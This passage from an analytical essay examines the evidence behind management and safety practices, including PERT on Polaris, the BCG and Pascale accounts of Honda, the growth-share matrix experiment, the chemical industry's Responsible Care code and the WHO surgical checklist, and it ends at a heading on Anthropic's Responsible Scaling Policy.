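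Following these procedures strictly can get in the way of the work, because general rules often fit particular situations badly. But an organisation that drops them loses the trust that comes with them. Many organisations therefore keep the official procedure and let staff work in whatever way seems practical, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations try to limit close inspection, because it would reveal the gap between the procedure and the work. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting the paperwork at face value.

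Martin, Enright's former employer, did something similar. Its planners set themselves earlier deadlines than the contract's, to leave room for delay. When the government asked for a PERT network, they drew one around the contract dates because they did not want officials to see the earlier ones. Anyone who checked the network would have learned that Martin had adopted PERT, but not when its engineers were really supposed to finish.

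Meyer and Rowan's theory fits the organisations that copied PERT better than it fits the Special Projects Office. PERT was new in 1958, so nobody would have thought an office negligent for not having it, but by the mid-1960s a defence contractor without it might well have looked backward. Meyer and Rowan also allow for organisations that turn their own methods into standards for others, which is close to what Raborn did. They expect efficiency to matter more where outsiders can easily judge the product. Outsiders could judge a finished missile by whether it flew, but Congress had to fund Polaris for years before there was one to test.

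Management fashion helps explain how a technique spreads, and decoupling helps explain why an organisation might keep one that its staff ignore. Neither explanation means the technique is bad. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, and they think staff who act in good faith may make such arrangements work well. But their argument means that an official procedure, even with complete paperwork, is weak evidence that people follow it.

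### The claim in 2026

Engwall found that researchers in project management had generally ignored Sapolsky's study. Booz Allen, which helped develop PERT, still tells the story of PERT's origin on its website in *How PERT Transformed Project Management*. In July 2026 Chao wrote in the *PM World Journal* that PERT "accelerated the delivery of the Polaris Program" and even "made the program possible". Chao was a high-school student, so her paper shows what a hard-working newcomer can still take away from the literature, not what leading researchers think.

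The paper warns against overestimating PERT's contribution and quotes the head of planning on Polaris, who found the method "cumbersome". But it cites Sapolsky's book only for a saving of 20 to 25 percent in development time, not for his finding that nobody admitted using the data. That saving is for the whole programme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of PERT. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Raborn finished an eight-year job three years early, which would be a saving of 37.5 percent.

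Two of Chao's other sources are more sceptical than her paper suggests. She takes her counts of documents and books about PERT from Morris, who goes on to say there is "considerable evidence that the method was deliberately oversold". She also cites the interview with Enright and Hamilton as evidence that central control of the schedule helped the Navy get money from Congress, but Hamilton explained there that PERT impressed Congress more than it helped the people building the missile.

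## Honda's motorcycles and the Boston Consulting Group: when the correction also becomes a story

Sapolsky undermined a famous claim about PERT by asking the people involved. Richard Pascale of Stanford's business school did the same to a famous account of how Honda came to dominate the American motorcycle market. In that account, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) explained Honda's rise with one of its own ideas, the experience curve. Pascale's version became at least as well known as BCG's.

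### The experience curve and the growth-share matrix

According to the experience curve, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time a company doubles its cumulative output, the total number of units it has ever made. Suppose the cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, and a motorcycle costs $500 to build once the company has made 10,000. The cost falls to $400 at 20,000 motorcycles, $320 at 40,000 and $256 at 80,000. At this rate, if the cost is c₀ after n₀ units, it is c₀ × (n/n₀)^−0.32 after n units, because 2^−0.32 is about 0.8.

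A competitor that has made only 10,000 motorcycles therefore spends almost twice as much to make each one as a company that has made 80,000. Armstrong, who counts the experience curve as management folklore, summarises the usual advice as making more, cutting prices to sell more, and moving down the curve before competitors catch up. This works only if making more causes costs to fall. If costs fall because of better machine tools that anyone can buy, the company that cuts its prices gives up profit without gaining a lead.

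BCG's growth-share matrix applies similar reasoning to a company with several products. It classifies each product by its market share relative to its largest competitor's and by how fast its market is growing. A product with a high relative share should have the most experience behind it, and so the lowest costs.

| | High relative share | Low relative share |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing market | Star: invest | Question mark: invest enough to lead, or get out |
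| Slow-growing market | Cash cow: collect the cash and spend it elsewhere | Dog: sell or close |

BCG claimed in 1970 that only companies with a balanced portfolio of products could fully exploit their opportunities for growth. By 1984 the firm no longer featured its growth/share matrix as a leading product, but the matrix's labels had become common business terms. Seeger (1984), in *Reversing the images of BCG's growth/share matrix*, warned that these labels tempted managers to "kick the dogs, cloister the cows, and throw our money at the stars".

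### BCG's explanation of Honda's success

In the early 1970s the British motorcycle industry was collapsing, and the government commissioned BCG to study its options. Between 1968 and 1974, British makers' share of the American market fell from 11 percent to 1 percent, while Honda's reached 43 percent. In *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (Boston Consulting Group, 1975), published on 30 July 1975, BCG argued that Honda's huge volumes allowed it to use specialised machinery and move down the experience curve. Lower costs led to lower prices, which won more customers and raised volume again. British companies had abandoned each class of motorcycle as soon as it became unprofitable, which let the Japanese move up from small machines to large ones. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan*, gives the fullest account of the report's argument and later influence.

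BCG had no figures for Honda's costs. It plotted prices against cumulative output and treated the prices as a "useful guide to movements in underlying costs". But cumulative output can only rise, so plotting any falling price against it will produce something like an experience curve, whatever made the price fall. BCG had even weaker evidence that Honda had planned all this. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) points out that BCG supported its claim about a Japanese "marketing philosophy" by citing a personnel director who said that Honda asked prospective dealers about their share of the local market.

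The report was mostly about the late 1960s and early 1970s, and covered Honda's arrival in America around 1960 in two short passages. One said that large sales in Japan had given Japanese makers low costs and a "springboard" into foreign markets. As with Shell, the story became more impressive as others retold it. By Mair's account, a Harvard Business School case study based on the report added much more detail and made Honda's strategy look clear and logical from the start.

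BCG's immediate readers had to decide whether the manufacturer Norton Villiers Triumph should get more public money. Classic Bike Guide's *Boston Consulting Group's Report* lists three strategies that BCG proposed. One was to build only 15,000 to 20,000 motorcycles a year and sell them for 30 to 40 percent more than Japanese ones. The government refused the money. In the Lords debate of 31 July, recorded in Hansard (1975), Lord Aberdare observed that much of the government's statement depended on BCG's report.

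### What Honda's executives remembered

Pascale brought together the executives who had set up Honda's American business and asked them what had happened. He published their answers in a 1984 article. Pascale (1982), a working paper, has the same main title, *Perspectives on Strategy*, so he may have done the interviews by then. The executives were recalling events from about twenty years earlier.

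Kihachiro Kawashima, the first president of American Honda, said the company had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima had suggested aiming for a tenth of American motorcycle imports. Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, did not question the figure or ask when the venture would break even. He authorised a million dollars, although Japanese currency controls limited what the team could spend.

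The team reached Los Angeles in 1959 with 300 motorcycles, split equally among four models. They expected the larger ones to sell best, since Americans rode large motorcycles. By spring 1960 about forty dealers were selling a hundred motorcycles a month, but the larger models began to leak oil and their clutches failed. Kawashima had to recall them, which left him with the smallest, the 50cc Super Cub. His team sold it through sporting-goods shops and other stores that had never stocked motorcycles. The advertising campaign that made it famous, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", began only in 1963, and Kawashima had preferred a different one. American Honda's sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965.

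Pascale concluded that Honda had succeeded by reacting quickly to surprises, and that Western consultants had imposed a tidy plan on a messy history. Other writers then told an even messier version. Super Cubs made up a quarter of Honda's original stock in America, but Steven Floyd and Bill Wooldridge wrote that Honda had brought them only for its staff to ride, and ordered some to sell after a representative of the retailer Sears noticed them. Another author credited the change of plan to "low-ranking sales staff", though the subsidiary's president was in charge.

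### Mintzberg and Goold on what the accounts were for

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg made Pascale's article famous. He believed that good strategies usually emerge as people try things and learn, and in 1987 he wrote that Honda's managers had made "almost every conceivable mistake" before they learned from the market what to sell. He admitted on the same page that this view was overstated. By 1991 he had scored the Honda case 1–0 for learning over planning, and he complained that BCG's analysts "apparently never bothered to ask" Honda how it had made its decisions.

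Michael Goold, who co-wrote the BCG report, replied in 1992. He conceded that the report had not examined how Honda formed its strategy, but said its purpose was to help the British industry decide what to do. He argued that an almost bankrupt industry couldn't afford to try one motorcycle after another until something sold.

*The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) collected contributions from both sides for the *California Management Review*. Mintzberg argued that a reader of BCG's report would conclude that strategists should shut themselves in an office and analyse competitors, and he said Honda would never have found its strategy that way. He also cited the British industry's further decline after 1975 as evidence against BCG. This was weak evidence, because the industry was already close to collapse and nobody knows how it would have fared with different advice. Goold answered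 that BCG's kind of analysis is useful for testing whether a strategy is viable, but not for thinking of one.

Goold had the stronger argument about the report's purpose. Ministers deciding whether to subsidise a factory needed to know how far its costs exceeded Honda's, not whether Honda had gained its advantage by luck. But Mintzberg was right that the report can't teach a company how to discover a product like the Super Cub. Richard Rumelt, who had written a teaching case based on BCG's report, judged that BCG's data could not prove Honda had intended its success, and that Pascale's could not rule out a coherent plan behind Honda's expansion between 1960 and 1980.

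### How both sides chose their facts

Mair compared seven accounts of Honda by strategy writers and found that each reduced the company to a single explanation and left out whatever did not fit. Pascale's account left out how much the American success resembled what Honda had already done in Japan. Honda had been selling small motorised bicycles through Japanese bicycle shops since 1952, bypassing the usual dealers, and the Super Cub had been a great success there from 1958. Fujisawa had also overruled subordinates who wanted to start in South-East Asia. According to a book by Tetsuo Sakiya, on which Mair relies heavily, Fujisawa had meant the Super Cub to be important to Honda's American business from the outset.

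Pascale's story also ends at a convenient moment, before American sales collapsed in 1966 from about 20,000 motorcycles a month and left Honda with a huge unsold stock. Sales recovered thanks to larger motorcycles, which the team had originally expected to sell.

BCG's consultants were just as selective. In 1985 James Abegglen and George Stalk attributed Honda's growth in Japan in the late 1950s to borrowing, high volume and low costs, without mentioning the Super Cub. They also described how Honda had fought off Yamaha in the early 1980s with price cuts, promotions, large stocks and a flood of new models. Five years later, when BCG was promoting speed as the key to competition, Stalk and Thomas Hout credited Honda's victory mainly to the new models.

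Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad credited Honda's success to its skill with engines and praised its NSX sports car as a triumph. Production of the NSX fell from 35 cars a day in 1991 to five in 1992. They also compared Honda with General Motors and Ford, which differed from it in many ways besides engines. Mair thought Toyota was a fairer comparison, and Toyota's market share in Japan was at least three times Honda's throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

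Mair's own account needs the same scrutiny. He believed Honda's real talent was reconciling opposites such as planning and learning. As evidence, he listed ten episodes from Honda's history and labelled each with the theories it illustrated. With so many labels available, almost any company's history would fit. He did find real omissions in the other accounts, but his list doesn't show that reconciling opposites made Honda successful.

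The economist John Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, concluded instead that there is "no true story" to find, and that the lesson about good products and suitable distribution is valid whether or not Honda planned its success. That lesson is reasonable advice for a manager launching a product, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to pay for a planning method, who needs to know whether planning contributed anything. There is also a fact about what Fujisawa expected in 1959, even if nobody can now recover it.

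### Interviews as evidence against a success story

Many readers accepted Pascale's version because it came from the people who had been there. But those people all worked for Honda and already knew it had succeeded. A story of plucky improvisation is also pleasant to tell, and safer for an exporter that might be accused of selling below cost to capture a foreign market.

Later interviews show how unstable such memories can be. Kawashima told Pascale that Sears had offered to sell Honda's motorcycles. Takayuki Kobayashi, who had been his head of sales, remembered an offer from the retailer Montgomery Ward and none from Sears. In 1998 Kawashima remembered both offers. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, who compared these accounts, think both companies probably made offers.

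They also found a third explanation in the 1998 interviews, apart from following orders or improvising. Kawashima said whenever he was about to do something, he first asked himself what Fujisawa would do. Fujisawa had avoided large distributors in Japan and had often demanded payment before delivery. In America, Kawashima turned down the department stores and eventually made dealers pay in advance, though both decisions risked losing sales.

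The parallel is striking, but the evidence for it again depends on Kawashima's memory, this time after almost forty years. His recollections have now supported two different theories of the same events. A document from 1959 would be better evidence than his memory. Honda had to work within Japan's currency controls, so it may have told officials in writing what it hoped to sell in America.

The most reliable details in Pascale's account are those that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. The equal split of the first shipment suggests that Honda did not know which model would sell, and the famous campaign began after sales had taken off. These facts are evidence against a detailed plan for America, but they fit a general plan to use high volume and low costs abroad. Fujisawa expressed that general plan when he described the vast Super Cub factory, which Honda opened in 1960, as an opportunity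 for "growing into an international Honda".

Sapolsky's interviews about PERT have some of the same weaknesses, but they are stronger evidence because he asked people in several organisations, within about twelve years of the events, whether they had used a particular set of reports. That is easier to remember accurately than whether they had a strategy.

Even if BCG was entirely right about Honda, the case would not show that the experience curve is a useful tool, because Honda did not hire BCG to plan its entry into America. A company that learned about the curve from a consultant might misjudge its own costs, or start a price war with a competitor that had read the same report.

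### An experiment on the growth-share matrix

Few studies have tested BCG's tools on people who use them. Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making*, reported an experiment in which most people who had seen the matrix chose a losing investment. They ran it between 1985 and 1990 with 1,015 students and managers in six countries. Each participant played an executive who could fund only one of two projects and whose company wanted to maximise profits.

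One project was an invention that would make a product called Digits cheaper to produce. It cost $1.5 million and would save $500,000 a year for ten years. The other was an advertising campaign for Sunbars. It cost $1.8 million and would earn $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight. That adds up to $1.5 million, so the campaign loses money even before discounting for the lower value of later money. At the 12 percent discount rate that some participants received, the invention gains about $1.3 million and the campaign loses about $0.8 million. But in the matrix, Digits was a dog and Sunbars was a star.

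The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. The main ones were a control group that received only the case, a group that also received a textbook description of the matrix, and a group that received an explanation of net present value, the standard method of discounting future profits.

| Group | Participants | Chose the losing project |
|---|---|---|
| Case only | 228 | 44.7% |
| Case and matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
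| Case and net present value | 232 | 37.1% |

The often-quoted 87 percent covers only participants who chose to use the matrix. People who dislike arithmetic may have been more likely to use it, so the figure exaggerates the harm. The fair comparison is between the randomly assigned groups, where seeing the matrix raised the share of bad choices by 19 percentage points. The matrix seems to have distracted people from the numbers. In the control group, 49 percent based their choice on calculated profit, compared with 22 percent in the matrix group. Of the 66 people in the matrix group who did calculate, 58 chose correctly.

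Critics could object that giving people a page about the matrix hints that they should use it, though textbooks and business schools give the same hint. Armstrong and Brodie tested the objection with another 118 managers. Of those given both the matrix and a profit-based method, 60 percent still chose the losing project, about the same as with the matrix alone. The hint is therefore not the whole explanation, though each group had only about forty people.

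Armstrong and Brodie acknowledged that the matrix could not have helped in their case, and said they had challenged colleagues to devise a case in which it would, but none had succeeded. Their participants, however, had reliable ten-year forecasts. Managers are more likely to want a rule of thumb when they lack such forecasts, and the experiment doesn't show whether the matrix helps or hurts in that situation.

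The marketing scholar Robin Wensley argued in a published comment that managers probably misuse matrix methods and that the study was flawed. Brodie and Armstrong agreed with both points in their reply, *Portfolio Planning Methods* (1994). But their original article had ended by advising against these methods "under all circumstances", which one artificial case can't justify.

Armstrong later overstated other evidence too. A 1987 study found that companies using the matrix earned a lower return on capital. In 1994 he and Brodie noted that unprofitable companies might have turned to the matrix for help, but two years later Armstrong cited the study as evidence that the matrix was harmful and left out that caveat.

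### Why findings against popular methods are hard to publish

The experiment took three years to get through review. Armstrong counted seven rounds, 14 referees and four journals. One referee thought the task might have been too demanding for undergraduates, and another thought it too simple. Two found the results hard to believe, while an editor said they were not controversial because the matrix had already attracted so much criticism. An editor eventually accepted the paper despite negative reviews.

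An author's complaints about his own referees are weak evidence of bias, and Armstrong acknowledged that his research might be bad. He had better evidence from experiments on reviewers. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 psychologists versions of a made-up paper with the same methods but different results. They were more likely to accept the paper when its results agreed with their beliefs, and tended to blame the methods when they didn't.

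Unwelcome findings may also attract less attention once published. Armstrong found that studies confirming escalation bias, the tendency to put more money into a failing project, received 4.3 citations a year on average, while those that failed to confirm it received 0.46. He did not adjust for the journals' prestige, so a preference for welcome findings may explain only part of the gap. The gap is still a reason to be careful with the mostly favourable research on strategy tools, including scenario planning, because studies that found no benefit may never have been published.

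Pascale's article also challenged a popular account, and Mintzberg thought it perhaps the most influential article in the management literature. It offered readers a vivid story and a new lesson about success, whereas Armstrong and Brodie only gave them a reason to stop using something. Armstrong's main remedy was for journals to judge a study's design before its results are known. This would help sound experiments with unwelcome results get published, and it would make referees consider how much a few executives' recollections could prove before reading them.

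## Safety codes tested against outcome data: chemical plants and operating theatres

Shell, the Polaris programme and American Honda are single cases, and much of the evidence about them comes from people's memories. Researchers have had better data on two safety practices, a code of conduct for chemical companies and a checklist for surgical teams. They could compare pollution, accidents and deaths across thousands of factories and about 200,000 operations.

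### What chemical companies promised and who checked

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

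The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, emergency planning and workers' safety. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it prescribed practices without setting targets for results. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper.

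At first, each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote.

In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 of the members' facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers. When the campaigners called again in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify each member's management system every three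 years.

Until then, a company could gain legitimacy from the code without changing how it ran its plants, much as defence contractors could from PERT. King and Lenox investigated whether members had changed their operations.

### Whether members cut pollution faster

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from factories that handle large enough amounts of listed chemicals. King and Lenox combined the reports up to 1996 with employment figures for 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business that year.

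Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the code began, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, so King and Lenox ran a second analysis based on how companies changed after joining or leaving. The estimate still pointed to slower improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the code had probably not helped, and were more cautious about saying it had done harm.

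The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. Someone looking only at members could have presented the decline as a success for the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code did some good that would count against it in a comparison of members with non-members.

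It is also hard to tell how much the results depend on which companies joined. Companies that struggle to cut pollution may join for advice, which would make the code look worse than it is. Others may join for publicity when they were about to clean up anyway, which would make it look better than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

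Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant would then count as a member's plant too. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't make the Louisiana plant cleaner. This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers use what they learned at one plant to improve the other.

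The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase would offset roughly four years of progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published study found that the code reduced pollution on average. Membership might increase pollution if it reassures critics and so reduces the pressure on a company to improve.

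### Accidents at the same kind of plant

The same two economists found a more favourable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, using federal records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The table, from their slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows yearly accidents per 100 plants. The last two columns are estimates for members' plants.

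| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without the code | Members with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process failures, or breaches of rules related to the code | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Members had more accidents per plant, but they also tended to be larger companies in more polluting industries. To account for such differences, the economists used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to reduce these pollutants by law, so the code's promise to cut pollution added little to their obligations, and they were more likely to join. The economists argue that this share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment for cleaning exhaust gases does not prevent falls or explosions.

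They estimated that the code reduced serious accidents at members' plants by 69 percent, but if the code had no effect, chance alone would still produce a result this strong between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. Every accident in the second row is also in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind and only 4.31 altogether. Wide margins of error may explain the inconsistency, but they also make the 69 percent a poor guide to the size of the effect.

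The economists also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, and found that the members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of about 30 percent given the members' actual rate. Matching can't correct for differences missing from the data, but both methods suggest that the code prevented some accidents.

One code could have these different effects because companies had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can often make a plant safer by paying more attention, and that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Workers also want to avoid injury. The code drew attention to safety by requiring chief executives to sign reports and answer to their peers at quarterly meetings, and plants to audit themselves. Cutting pollution often required expensive equipment, and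 companies gained little from reducing emissions that the law did not limit.

This explanation fits the results, but the economists proposed it after seeing them. The two studies also used different instruments, so some of the difference between their results may come from the methods.

After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drilling companies set up a programme modelled on the Responsible Care code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say there was no empirical evidence at the time that this or any other self-regulation programme had reduced accidents. The code's reputation was therefore unearned when the commission relied on it, although the two researchers' own study later gave it some support.

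The code may also have served its original purpose of protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after the industry set up its programme. Companies can gain this benefit without reducing accidents or air pollution.

### Whether outside auditors made a difference

King and Lenox had suggested that the code needed informed outsiders who could check members and impose penalties. The industry responded to their research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification to a new security programme. The reply was fair, since a study of the old programme can't show whether a new one works.

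The 2005 rule change allowed researchers to test the new rule. They compared changes at members' plants after certification with changes at non-members' plants over the same years, to cancel out industry-wide trends. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

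Li and colleagues cited a 2013 version of the emissions study in their 2014 draft as evidence that members cut pollution after certification began, but the study's published version no longer supported that. Their draft also found no significant reduction in accidents from the code as a whole between 1995 and 2010. They suggested that other companies had caught up, or that the code had helped only its early adopters. The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit.

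These results show that the existence of audits is weak evidence of better outcomes. They don't show that all outside checking is useless, because the auditors certified how a company managed safety and pollution, and a company can have good procedures and still choose modest targets. The American Chemistry Council counts more than 2,000 such audits since 2004 in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026).

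In July 2026, *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (American Chemistry Council, 2026) claimed that the association's members were three times safer than the chemical industry overall. It did not adjust for differences between their plants and other companies' plants. An earlier release, *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (American Chemistry Council, 2024), said members had improved "because of" the code, but its figures came from the members and it did not estimate how they would have done without the code.

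### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff check, for example, that they have the right patient, have given any antibiotics needed and have counted the sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications from 11 to 7 percent.

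Atul Gawande, the senior researcher, told the Harvard Gazette that there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the surgical checklist (*Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*, 2009). Four countries had already set up national programmes.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Each hospital also had a local leader for the project, support from its administration and feedback on its weaknesses, which an ordinary hospital might not have. The result for deaths rested on small numbers, roughly 56 before and 32 after. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the fall in the death rate from 0.9 to 0.6 percent was not statistically significant.

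The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 percent, an extra 22.5 patients in every 100. If those extra patients had the average 11 percent risk of complications, preventing all their complications would have lowered the overall rate by about 2.5 percentage points. The rate fell by 4 points, so some of the improvement must have had other causes. Other patients may have received five steps instead of three, or the introductions and briefings may have improved teamwork. Some of the improvement may also have been unrelated to the checklist.

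### The same checklist across Ontario

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital when it had started using one, and were able to study 101 of them. For each, they compared three months before the checklist with three months after it, using the province's health records and adjusting for differences between patients.

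| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. A halving of deaths is therefore very unlikely in Ontario, but a modest benefit is quite possible, so "unproven" describes the result better than "ineffective". If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, the hospitals avoided about 64 deaths in three months.

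Ontario's patients were at lower risk, because about 60 percent went home the same day, so the checklist had less harm to prevent. But among patients admitted to hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, also far from a halving. The Ontario study, like the earlier one, had no separate control group. If surgery was getting safer for other reasons, the comparison would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

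### Whether hospitals really used it

Defenders of the checklist replied that many hospitals had probably ticked the boxes without using it properly. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations, and someone at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed it. MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* included the line "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely". The published figures came from early 2013, more than two years after the last hospital in the study started using the checklist, so they show little about how staff used it in the months that Urbach and colleagues examined.

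The reply is plausible. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, write that many hospitals use the checklist rarely or badly. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert, told Newsday that improvement requires a culture change led from the top (*Safety checklists for surgery may not lower deaths, complications*).

Poor use doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies. After the eight hospitals introduced the checklist, staff still missed at least one of the six basic steps for 43 percent of patients, yet patient outcomes improved a great deal. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals supported the checklist with training or some other special effort, although the training may have been much lighter than in the smaller studies. Urbach and colleagues note that later studies found effects as large as the original only when hospitals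 combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system.

To test the defenders' reply, researchers would have to define proper use before they knew how each hospital's patients had fared. They could send observers to a random sample of operations in each hospital to record whether the team stopped, spoke and checked each item. If the reply is right, deaths should fall more in hospitals whose teams did this more often.

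Paper records are cheaper but less useful for this. Sibhatu, Taye and colleagues (2022), in *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, audited patients' charts in 172 Ethiopian health facilities. Such an audit can cover a whole country and find missing forms, but a completed form doesn't prove that staff spoke to each other. Fridrich and colleagues' survey also relied on the hospitals' own records.

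Comparing individual operations can also mislead researchers. Staff may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding badly and there is no time. Patients whose teams completed it would then do better even if the checklist had no effect. A safer test would randomly choose some hospitals for intensive coaching and compare all their patients with all the patients at the other hospitals.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two randomised trials that come closer to that standard. In one, Chaudhary and colleagues randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the overall complication rate did not. The staff knew each patient's group and may have carried habits from one group to the other, which would make the checklist look less effective than it was.

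In two Norwegian hospitals, five surgical specialties introduced the checklist one after another in random order, and complications fell significantly in a sample of 4,475 procedures. But the researchers left out the 25.6 percent of procedures in the checklist phase where staff had not complied. If those were the rushed or difficult ones, leaving them out made the checklist look better. Keeping every procedure in its assigned group would have avoided this problem and shown what a hospital could expect from the checklist when staff don't always comply.

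Most of the other evidence is weaker. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies, none of them randomised trials and five of them before-and-after comparisons. The two trials make it likely that the checklist has some benefit when surgical teams use it, but Ontario's results suggest that ordering hospitals to use it doesn't reliably produce the large improvement that made it famous.

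### Why researchers could test these practices

Both practices had many users, and researchers could make some useful comparisons. Many chemical companies stayed outside Responsible Care, and Ontario's hospitals started using the checklist at different times over two years. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost every company adopts a code at once, which leaves researchers with no comparison group.

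Much of the data also came from outside the programmes. Factories had to report their emissions to one federal agency and their serious accidents to another. These records have flaws. For instance, members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully than other companies. But the trade association could not choose which figures researchers saw. In the eight-hospital study, the checklist's designers trained the people who counted the complications. The Ontario study had independent records of deaths but relied on hospitals to report whether they used the checklist, so the dispute about its results is mostly about how well hospitals followed the checklist.

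Deaths after surgery were also frequent enough to detect a large change. By the rates that Urbach and colleagues report, nearly 1,500 patients died across all the hospitals in the six months they studied at each one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had only 304 serious accidents to study, over 14 years, and their estimates were much less certain. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents, of which there were about a hundred. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal is so rare that none of these studies can show whether Responsible Care makes another one less likely.

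## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what it promised, what changed and what it can be credited with

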